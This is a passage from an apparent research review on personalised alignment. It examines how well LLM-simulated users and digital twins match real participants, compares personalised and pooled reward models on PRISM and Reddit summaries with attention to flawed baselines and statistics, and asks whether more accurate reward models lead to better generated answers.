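
### A simulated twin for each participant

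PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, includes the most direct test of simulated users in personalised alignment. In the study, 530 PRISM participants each talked to four models and ranked them. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another had information about the user in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had trained the other two on PRISM, one as a pooled model and the other as a personalised model with a learned embedding for each user.

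They then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographics, their description of their values and their instructions to a chatbot. In one condition, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it received the same topic instructions as the participant, talked to the four models itself and then ranked them. The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 people.

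Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / 6

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is easier to interpret than τ.

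| Compared with the participant's ranking | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order | Same top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people are. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the four models. Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into a second ranking. The two rankings had different favourites in 31% of trials, so a simulator can't be expected to match every ranking.

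This baseline is fair for the transcript judge, which saw the same conversations as the participant, but it is too strict for the simulated user that held its own conversations, because a real participant who started again with the same four models might also have ranked them differently. Nobody measured how often that happens. The baseline also doesn't show how stable people's tastes are over time, because participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session.

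The second condition looks worse against a different baseline, a program that always picks the personalised model. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that participants ranked this model first in about a third of trials, so the program would match the participant's top choice about as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. The transcript judge beat this program by about seven percentage points.

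### Position bias

Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the models, so each position should have held the favourite in about 25% of trials. For people, the figures ranged from 23% to 29%. The transcript judge ranked the first model best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. After its own conversations, GPT-4o favoured the first model in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, although the ranking prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence its choice.

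Because the order was random, this bias didn't favour any one model across the whole experiment. But it made individual rankings noisier, and individual rankings matter most for personalisation. Averaging over different orders, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with pairs of answers, would reduce the noise. With four models, four rankings are enough to put every model in every position once, so some of the gap between GPT-4o and the participants might take little extra compute to close.

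### Holding the conversation

The simulated participants also talked about different topics from the human ones. People brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict, immigration to the UK and recent news. GPT-4o tended to produce general policy debates, such as those about remote work, work–life balance and universal basic income. Its conversations resembled one another much more than people's did. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations were the most varied.

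Kirk and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |

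The prompt is partly responsible because it instructed GPT-4o to reflect its assigned traits and preferences, and repeating the profile is close to doing that. The prompt also called for a casual tone, but the messages were still polished and wordy. A better prompt might fix some of this. However, a third version of the simulation, which began with the participant's real opening message, still matched the top choice in only about 32% of trials, so topic choice can't be the main reason for the low accuracy.

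Odd simulated users also change the behaviour of the models they are supposed to test. On similar ten-point scales, the four models' answers were 0.4 points more flattering, 0.9 points more specific and 1.3 points more opinionated with simulated users than with people. With real users, when one side became more flattering, the other tended to do the same in the next turn, whereas with simulated users the models became less flattering after a flattering message. A simulated test could therefore miss a chatbot's tendency to become more flattering over a long conversation.

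Models newer and stronger than GPT-4o are not necessarily better at simulating users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. Their index, which runs from 0 to 100, averages scores for four aspects of the user's behaviour, the effect on the customer-service agent's success rate, and the similarity of the user's ratings to people's. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated people.

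The simulated customers gave all their information at once, showed little frustration and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale, and how human it seemed by 55%. Errors like these can change which of two agents looks better if one depends more on cooperative users.

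Two other papers compare simulated users with real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large overall gap between their behaviour and that of real users. The simulators reproduced some patterns of real behaviour, missed others and added some that real users don't show. Combining complementary pairs of simulators was a first step towards closing the gap. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studied how users respond when a chatbot challenges an opinion they have stated. Its main simulator, a GPT model, adjusted its pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead.

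That simulator mostly disputed claims that were wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. This is a serious fault in tests of whether chatbots flatter people who are mistaken, because the simulated user has to stay mistaken. Telling the simulator to limit what it knew restored much of the missing reaction. A second GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, so the choice of simulator matters.

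### Do the overall rankings survive?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that simulation recovers the broad order of the four chatbots, even though it predicts individuals poorly. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings and gives each chatbot a positive number called its worth. The probability that a chatbot ranks first is its worth divided by the sum of all four worths. The same rule applied to the remaining three gives second place, and so on. The worths from simulated rankings correlated with those from people's rankings at 0.99 for the transcript judge and 0.98 for the simulated conversations.

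Each of these correlations is based on only four points, and people clearly preferred two of the models to the other two. A correlation this high is therefore possible even when two similar models are ranked in the wrong order. For example, the participants' top choices imply worths in a ratio of roughly 1.7 : 1.6 : 1 : 0.8, and swapping the first two values still gives a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

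The transcript judge ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the participants' order on the comparison that matters most for personalised alignment. Participants barely distinguished the two, so chance may explain both this reversal and the correct order from the simulated conversations. The simulation that started from real opening messages ordered the top two models correctly but swapped the bottom two. Only one of the three simulations recovered the full order.

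It may seem strange that such poor individual predictions add up to a good overall ranking. Random errors partly explain it, because they cancel over many trials. Suppose a judge agrees with the user on a fraction a of comparisons, whichever model is better. If the true win rate is w, the judge will report

½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

The factor 2a − 1 equals Kendall's tau when there are no ties. With a tau of 0.22, a model that people prefer 60% of the time would win only 52.2% of simulated comparisons. The simulation still ranks the two models correctly, but detecting the smaller difference takes about 20 times as many comparisons.

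But random errors can't be the whole explanation, because they would have pushed the four simulated worths close together. The simulated worths typically differed from people's by only about 0.01, on a scale where the four presumably add up to 1, so GPT-4o must have preferred the two fine-tuned models about as strongly as people did.

A likely reason is that the simulated user shares people's general tastes. People and simulated users favoured longer, more specific and more flattering answers to about the same degree, and both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers. A judge with these tastes can rank models by general appeal without knowing anything about the individual. Simulation is therefore useful for checking whether a new model is much better or worse than an old one. It gives much weaker evidence for comparing a pooled model with a personalised one when the two have similar general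 appeal and differ mainly in how well they fit each person.

### Simulators trained on real people

Prompting GPT-4o with a profile is a simple method. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced simulators exist and mention two that use reinforcement learning.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to copy users' exact words teaches it style rather than opinions. Their simulator first describes what the user probably believes, wants, values and feels, along with the user's position and way of communicating, and then writes the reply. During training, a language-model judge compares both the description and the reply with what the real user wrote, and closer matches earn a higher reward.

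Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on replies from thousands of real people, including book reviews, comments on the news and messages to chatbots. It averaged 13.2 on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match, compared with 9.5 for the same model before training. On chatbot conversations, the part of the test closest to personalised alignment, it scored 6.1 and the best competing method scored 5.8. That part had no user profiles because the source data doesn't identify users precisely enough.

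In a separate test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. Its average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. This is a real improvement, but the test covered what people would write and did not have HumanLM choose between chatbot answers.

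HumanLM's training also didn't carry over to a different task. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, a version trained on Reddit opinions scored 46.9, far below GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that version was trained to comment on family quarrels and was tested on tasks like rebooking flights. The index also compares groups of users, so it can't measure how well HumanLM imitates one person. Still, anyone using a trained simulator for a new purpose should check it again on real users.

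Simulated users also drift out of character. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may be cheerful after a few turns. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for staying consistent with its assigned persona, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

But none of these personas was a real person whose replies the researchers could check, so the result shows only that the model sticks to its description. Sticking to it could even make a simulator less realistic. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that people change their minds and adapt how they speak, and that the reward used in their own study may penalise this. In PRISM-X, people varied more from one conversation to the next than their simulated counterparts did.

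### More information about each person

Another way to improve a simulated user is to give it much more information about the person. A digital twin is a language model that uses a real person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans on which twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. The paper also mentions that on another benchmark, Psych-201, giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

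The 88% needs to be compared with the result for a model that knows nothing about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. People from the same dataset took part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%.

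| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Even random answers get 63%, because most answers on a scale are not far apart. Giving the model over 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over giving it no information about them, and the 0.2-point gain over demographics alone could be due to chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Average errors were often low because the predictions stayed close to what is typical of people. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

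The correlation is more informative because it measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Copying the average person doesn't improve it. The correlation was higher with the 500 answers than with demographics, so the model found something individual in them, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. The twins were tested on survey questions and experiments rather than choices between chatbot answers, for which a person's past choices might be a better guide.

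## Do personalised reward models beat one model trained on everyone's preferences?

Personalised reward models easily beat pooled ones on invented users with opposed tastes. Published results on real people's choices conflict. On PRISM, they range from a ten-point gain over a pooled model to a loss of more than ten points. The largest gain came from faulty data, and some of the largest losses came from a tiny test set or unequal training data. Setting these results aside, the better methods differ from a pooled model by a few points at most, in either direction.

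### Where the pooled model wins

Ryan and colleagues compared several methods on PersonalRewardBench, their set of contested pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The table gives accuracy on the PRISM part for Llama models of three sizes. The judges in it are language models that pick an answer without training on PRISM.

| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge without user information | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
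| Judge with demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Judge with remembered facts | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe, best version | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| Pooled model | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled model with personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
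| Pooled model with personas and past choices | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The pooled model beat GPO, VPL and PAL by 3 to 10 points. It also led on the Chatbot Arena part, where it scored 68% to 71% and the other three scored 54% to 61%.

Adding SynthesizeMe's written personas to the pooled model, with or without past choices, changed its accuracy on PRISM by between −1.6 and +0.5 points. The 95% margins of error are about 1.7 points, so these changes could all be noise. This is the best-controlled comparison in the table, because the models with and without personas were trained on the same pairs. However, about 40% of those pairs had no persona, because the users had too little data to write one from.

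Demographic information raised the smallest judge's accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly lowered the largest judge's. SynthesizeMe was more reliable, and it also raised accuracy on PRISM by 0.5 to 2.8 points for all seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models that Ryan and colleagues tried. The best of these scored 58.9%, still below the 3B pooled model.

The personas may describe their users only loosely, and many would apparently suit almost anybody. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each persona with what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. For personas written by the 70B model, it found a strong match 56% of the time when the two came from the same person and 46% to 47% of the time when they came from different people.

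In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a pooled model scored 77.9% on PRISM, and seven personalised models scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. But these figures use a single test pair from each of 139 new users, so chance alone gives a margin of error of about 7 points. On the full test set, the pooled model scored 64.5% and the personalised ones between 49.1% and 62.7%. The pooled model still came first, but its lead over the best personalised model fell from 3.6 points to 1.8. All nine models in the comparison, including a second pooled one, did better on the small set, so its pairs were probably easier than average. The 77.9% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how well pooled models predict choices in PRISM.

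### Where personalisation wins

Three papers that introduce new methods report gains on PRISM for both seen and unseen users. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, which gives each user a weighted mix of shared basic rewards. Meta reward modelling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *One Adapts to Any*, keeps the weighted mix but learns starting weights that a few examples can quickly adjust. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user's tastes as a probability distribution that is wider when there is little evidence about the user.

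The table gives accuracy for seen users, then unseen ones. Rezk and colleagues tested only unseen users.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made model | 58.8 / 57.3 | 59.5 / 59.5 | 54.7 / 54.9 | – |
| Pooled model | 64.0 / 61.0 | 64.3 / 64.2 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 64.5 |
| VPL | 64.6 / 58.2 | 64.6 / 64.0 | 59.6 / 58.8 | 60.3 |
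| PAL | 70.8 / 59.0 | 61.7 / 61.4 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 62.5 |
| LoRe | 71.0 / 71.0 | 63.0 / 63.1 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 60.3 |
| Meta reward modelling | – | 64.8 / 64.9 | – | – |
| Variational reward factorisation | – | – | 62.1 / 61.6 | – |

In its original paper, LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points for new users, with about four examples from each. Nobody else has come close to this. In the other three columns, LoRe is never more than 0.4 points above the pooled model and is usually below it. (Rezk and colleagues tested two versions of LoRe, and the table shows the better one.) Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's authors told them privately that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published figures. Rezk and colleagues also blame data preparation for the released code's failure to reproduce those figures. The 71% is not usable as evidence, and the other figures in the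 same column are doubtful too.

With the same embeddings as the pooled model, meta reward modelling improved accuracy by only 0.5 points for seen users and 0.7 for unseen ones. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% and 65.2%, but those figures use embeddings from a newer ready-made reward model, which was already 0.6 to 1.0 points more accurate before any training on PRISM. Their method gives each user only two weights, which move one small step from a shared starting point, so some of the gain may come from a better starting point for everybody. Comparing accuracy before and after the step would show how much.

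Lee and colleagues report a larger gain of 2.1 points for seen users and 1.4 for unseen ones. This gain depends heavily on a loss function that tones down uncertain predictions. When the researchers replaced it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, about two points below the pooled model. The pooled model had no comparable protection against overconfidence and might have done better with it.

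*P-GenRM* reports the best results on PersonalRewardBench. Its model writes an analysis of the user's preferences and a scoring scheme before it scores an answer. On the PRISM part, it reached 65.3% with an 8B model and 66.2% with a 70B one, compared with 63.3% and 63.4% for models trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Combining 16 scorings for the user with 8 for similar users raised the 8B result to 68.1%. Much of that gain seems to come from repetition, since 32 scorings for the user alone gave 67.7%. The pooled models scored each answer once and wrote no reasoning, so personalisation is not the only difference between the two approaches.

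In the same paper, the 8B model was right 65.8% of the time when given eight scorings for the user, but only 57.7% of the time when given eight scorings for similar users instead. This is probably the best evidence that a reward model trained on PRISM uses something specific to the individual. It isn't conclusive, because the analyses of the similar users may have been written with other questions in mind. The gap may also come more from similar users' preferences lowering accuracy than from the user's own preferences raising it.

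### Better for everyone or better for each person?

A personalised model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about individuals. It usually has more parameters, a different loss function or stronger protection against overfitting, and any of these can improve its estimate of what people like in general.

Eldagla and colleagues' method, reward basis decomposition, models the preferences users share separately from each user's deviations, so they could measure how much each part improved accuracy. On 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, the method was 3 points more accurate than a ready-made reward model, while LoRe was 3 points less accurate. But setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all the gain came from modelling shared preferences.

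The result held for the users with the most data, including 37 people with at least 250 pairs each, and for new users. Fitting a deviation to five of a new user's pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the common part alone. With up to 50 pairs, accuracy matched that of the common part but did not exceed it. On PRISM, a user's own fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than the preferences fitted to a randomly chosen other person.

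LoRe performed poorly on Community Alignment because it overfit. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, while Eldagla and colleagues' method predicted 72.5% of training choices and 67% of new ones. Personal weights give a model more ways to memorise its training data and, unless constrained, can make its predictions worse for everyone.

A null result could also mean that the method is too weak to detect real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on differences they had created. For invented users with opposed preferences, a user's own fitted preferences beat another user's by about 40 points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so even PRISM's few pairs per user are enough to detect a strong, simple preference.

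This is good evidence that neither dataset contains large individual differences of the kind the method can represent. It is weaker evidence against subtle differences, because the embeddings come from a general-purpose reward model that may have discarded details that matter only to some people. Planting a preference directly in the embeddings can't test whether that happened.

### Why the numbers disagree

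Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test pairs. SynthesizeMe with an 8B Llama judge scored 55.2% on the contested PRISM pairs. Cai and colleagues also ran it with an 8B Llama judge, but did not limit the PRISM pairs to contested ones, and got 63.9% for seen users and 63.4% for unseen users. The difference of more than 8 points is larger than almost any reported gain from personalisation.

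Lee and colleagues used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers from each turn. Such pairs should be easier to predict, yet their pooled model scored 4 points lower than Cai and colleagues'. A likely reason is the backbone, the pretrained network that each method adapts. Cai and colleagues started from a reward model that already predicted 59.5% of PRISM choices, while Lee and colleagues started from a small language model that predicted 55%. The backbone's size seems to matter less, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points when Lee and colleagues replaced their 0.6B backbone with an 8B one.

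The ready-made models also show why a pooled baseline is necessary. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training on PRISM without any user information raised accuracy from 59.5% to about 64%. A paper that compared a personalised model only with the ready-made one would count that gain as a benefit of personalisation.

The number of examples per person also varies. Bose and colleagues had about four for each new user, and Lee and colleagues had about ten. Eldagla and colleagues found that five pairs were too few to improve on the part of a model shared by all users. If that holds in general, several of these tests were unlikely to show a benefit from personalisation.

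Tuning is harder to compare because papers describe it in less detail. Lee and colleagues searched a grid of 240 settings for their own method, but tuned the baselines by the procedures in the original papers, which used other backbones. For PRISM, Rezk and colleagues mostly reused their settings from the Reddit summaries. They also had to alter PReF so that it could score single answers, and they left out the pretrained reward model that one version of LoRe normally relies on. Personalised methods have more settings than a pooled model, so more can go wrong, which may partly explain their poor results in that paper.

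Differences like these can reverse a ranking even with synthetic users. On the most varied version of PersonalLLM, LoRe beat the pooled model by 7 points in Bose and colleagues' experiments but lost to it by 1.4 points in Lee and colleagues'.

### Baselines that mislead

Rezk and colleagues trained two pooled models. One takes its score from the last token of the answer and reached 64.5% on the full PRISM test set. The other averages a score over all the tokens and reached 59.2%. All seven personalised models did worse than the first pooled model, but four did better than the second. A research team that had used only the weaker pooled model could have published a positive result in good faith.

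Ryan and colleagues' pooled model had an advantage because it trained on more data, probably about six or seven times as much as the personalised methods. It used the unfiltered set of 43,532 PRISM pairs. The personalised methods needed a history for each user, so they learned from the filtered set, where the 280 training users probably supplied about 6,500 pairs.

When Cai and colleagues gave all the trained methods the same users' data, GPO and VPL tied with the pooled model. In Ryan and colleagues' 8B results, the two methods had trailed it by 6 to 8 points. The two studies also used different test pairs, but the unequal data in Ryan and colleagues' comparison probably explains much of the change.

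Whether the extra data was unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A company choosing a product would use all the data it has, so a pooled model would have a real advantage if it could learn from more of that data. But a test of whether information about the user helps should give both models the same pairs.

### What the prompt gives away

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which allows a pooled model to personalise without being told who is asking. The best it can do is to predict the average choice of the people likely to have written that prompt:

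P(A over B | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(A over B | x, u)

Here P(u | x) is the probability that user u wrote prompt x. If everyone is equally likely to have written it, the formula gives the population's average preference. If only people who share a preference would write it, the formula gives that preference, and knowing which of them wrote the prompt gives no further information about it.

Suppose half of all users always prefer short answers and the other half long ones. If prompts contain no clues about which a user prefers, a pooled model scores 50% and a perfect personalised model 100%. Now suppose people ask only about sport or philosophy, equally often, and that 90% of those who ask about sport prefer short answers while 90% of those who ask about philosophy prefer long ones. A pooled model can now score 90% by predicting short answers for sport and long ones for philosophy. People disagree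 as much as before, but the most that personalisation can add has fallen from 50 percentage points to 10.

Earlier turns in a conversation can reveal even more about a user's taste than the topic does. After the first turn, a PRISM conversation continues from the answer the participant rated highest. If a reward model's input includes the conversation so far, as in Cai and colleagues' models, it therefore contains an answer this user has already chosen. Over 90% of the PRISM data in PersonalRewardBench is multi-turn, so a pooled model tested on it usually has some evidence of the user's taste, even without a user ID or profile.

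Nobody seems to have measured how much these clues contribute. Removing the earlier turns would show the effect of the conversation. Testing the effect of the topic is harder because it requires prompts that users didn't choose, such as the shared ones in Community Alignment. If the pooled model's accuracy fell on such prompts and the personalised model's didn't, the tie on PRISM would mean that both models had learned people's tastes, but in different ways.

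### The Reddit summaries

Personalisation is more likely to help on the Reddit TL;DR data, because annotators didn't write the posts, so a post reveals little about who is judging it, and many annotators made thousands of choices. The table shows accuracy on unseen users. For the first three papers, the models trained on 150 pairs from each of 20 seen users.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
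| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model | 64.3% | 68.2% | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| PAL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 87.0% |
| LoRe | 66.7% | 68.8% | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| The paper's own new method | LoRe | 69.5% | 62.4% | – |

In Rezk and colleagues' test, PAL beat the pooled model by 13 points and LoRe beat it by 9. One reason may be that Rezk and colleagues trained on about 2,100 pairs from each of ten users, far more than the other papers used. Another may be that the preferences were not the annotators' own. They describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, which sounds more like Li and colleagues' altered version of the data, in which seven annotators always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter.

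The scores fit the explanation that the labels follow two fixed, opposed tastes. With a 70/30 split, a pooled model that always picks the longer summary is right 70% of the time, close to the 73.7% here. Rezk and colleagues' second pooled model scored only 38.7%. A trained model would rarely score so far below chance on ordinary human choices, but with two opposed camps it easily could, by matching the smaller camp's preferences. If the labels do follow two fixed tastes, the result shows that PAL and LoRe can distinguish the two camps, which is much easier than learning what a real annotator likes.

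The other three papers use the annotators' real choices and show smaller but fairly consistent gains. LoRe beat the pooled model in all three. Its largest lead was 6.2 points, in Bose and colleagues' experiments, on unseen users when trained on 100 pairs per seen user. With 150 pairs, the pooled model improved by 4.3 points and the lead shrank to 2.4, so the pooled model had probably been short of data rather than unable to fit the annotators.

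Cai and colleagues followed the same design, and their pooled model reached 67.8% with 100 pairs, compared with 60.0% in the original. That left LoRe only 0.8 points ahead for unseen users. The ready-made reward model, which neither team trained on the summaries, also scored about 5 points higher in the later paper, so better tuning can't fully explain the difference. The two teams must have prepared the data differently or used different versions of the model.

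A gain of one or two points on real annotators is plausible for this dataset, since Dong and colleagues found that a majority vote already matches each annotator's choices more than 80% of the time.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The pooled and personalised models should train on the same pairs, with the same backbone and the same number of tuning attempts. Eldagla and colleagues switched off the personal part of a trained model, which keeps the data and the backbone the same. A separate pooled model is still worth training, because the common part may have learned to rely on the personal part and do worse without it.

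Test data should come from whole conversations that the models haven't seen, and some of it should come from users they haven't seen. Holding out individual turns isn't enough in PRISM, because if a conversation's second turn is in the test set and its third is in the training set, the third turn's context contains the answer the user preferred in the second.

Researchers should also shuffle the users' identities. Giving each person someone else's profile or history at test time shows whether the model relies on information about the user, but not whether that information helps. A model might score 65% with the right history and 58% with the wrong one, while a pooled model also scores 65%. A stronger test is to retrain the model with shuffled identities, which keeps the extra parameters and removes only the link between people and their choices. If the retrained model does as well as the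 original, the original's gain over the pooled model didn't come from learning individual preferences.

An in-context baseline tests how well a simple prompt can do. *P-GenRM* reports that adding a user's past choices to a judge's prompt raised accuracy on PRISM by 4.2 points with the 8B model and 3.1 points with the 70B model. Demographics added less than one point. The past choices might have taught the judge what PRISM participants like in general, so this baseline needs a shuffled version too, with another user's choices in the prompt. It should also use a current language model.

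Margins of error should treat users, rather than pairs, as the independent units. Ryan and colleagues' margin of 1.7 points is about what 3,000 independent pairs would give. But their test set has around eight pairs per user, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. For m pairs per user with correlation ρ between a model's successes on them, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

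With eight pairs per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.3, so 1.7 points becomes 2.2. A simple way to allow for the correlation is to draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's pairs, and recalculate the difference between the two models many times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Most of these papers repeat the experiment with new random seeds or new splits of the same people, but that doesn't replace this step because it can't show how much the result would change with different people.

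Noise also distorts the results for the worst-served users. Cai and colleagues report that their method was right on only 38% of pairs for the worst 10% of PRISM users, but noise alone could produce a similar figure. If a model had a 65% chance of being right on every pair for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring 10% of users would still average about 37%. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the worst-served users on one set of pairs and measuring their accuracy on another.

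Most of the gains discussed here are close to the smallest difference these datasets can detect. If two models make different predictions on 20% of pairs, a test with 3,000 independent pairs measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 1.6 points. Measuring it to within half a point would take about 31,000 pairs, nearly half of those that can be drawn from PRISM.

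## Do better preference predictions lead to better answers?

When a personalised reward model predicts people's choices better than a pooled one, the improvement is useful only if it also leads to better answers from a chatbot using the reward model.

### How a score changes the text

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the system shows the user the one with the highest reward. The reward model only has to compare finished answers, as it did in training, but the developer has to pay for N answers each time.

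Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the answer is still being written. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and the answer so far, y_<t, it gives each possible next token v a probability π(v | x, y_<t). The system takes the most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest

score(v) = log π(v | x, y_<t) + λ · r(v | x, y_<t)

λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the answer so far is "The film was", and the language model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 and "superb" 0.1. The logarithms are −0.7 and −2.3. If the rewards are 0 for "good" and 1 for "superb", then at λ = 1 "good" has the higher score, −0.7 against −1.3. At λ = 2, "superb" has the higher score, −0.3 against −0.7. This method generates only one answer, but the reward model has to score unfinished sentences, and it is usually trained on complete answers.

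Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-reward answers more probable in small steps. With a pooled reward, one round of training works for all users. Rezk and colleagues consider that repeating the training for each user would take too much computation and that best-of-N is too slow, so they tested guided decoding.

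*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already given reason to doubt that more accurate preference predictions lead to better answers. In ordinary RLHF, without personalisation, it found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it.

### Policy accuracy

To test the combined score that guided decoding uses, Rezk and colleagues add up the token scores over a whole answer:

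S(y) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ · r(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Policy accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the user's preferred answer has the higher combined score S. Pairwise accuracy is the same share calculated from the reward alone. Suppose the preferred answer has a total reward of 3 and the rejected one has 1. The reward model ranks them correctly, but if their total log-probabilities are −60 and −50, S ranks them wrongly unless λ is above 5. Both measures only test the ranking of existing answers, so neither shows what the model would write.

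Kendall's tau between pairwise accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries, depending on the size of the language model, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe had 83% pairwise accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. A method with a small separate network for each user had 77% pairwise accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy.

These correlations come from only about eight methods. With eight methods, tau for two unrelated rankings would fall between about −0.57 and 0.57 in 95% of cases, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderately strong one.

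Choosing a reward model by pairwise accuracy would have worked quite well in these tests, despite the "selection crisis" in the paper's title. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe was the most accurate reward model that could guide decoding, and it had by far the highest policy accuracy. On PRISM, a pooled reward model was the most accurate, and its policy accuracy ranked first or second of eight at every size of language model.

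Every method except LoRe had lower policy accuracy on the Reddit summaries than the unguided language model, which scored 62% to 65%. Part of that drop may come from a difference in the formulas. The formula for the unguided model averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, while the one for guided models adds them up, which penalises long answers because every extra token contributes a negative number.

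### Titles written by the users

Testing generated text directly requires a reference text to compare it with. Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from an existing collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. The language model writes a title for an abstract, and the researcher's own title is the reference. Each preference pair compares the researcher's title with the title of another paper that has a similar abstract. The test covers 126 researchers who were absent from training, with about 49 pairs each.

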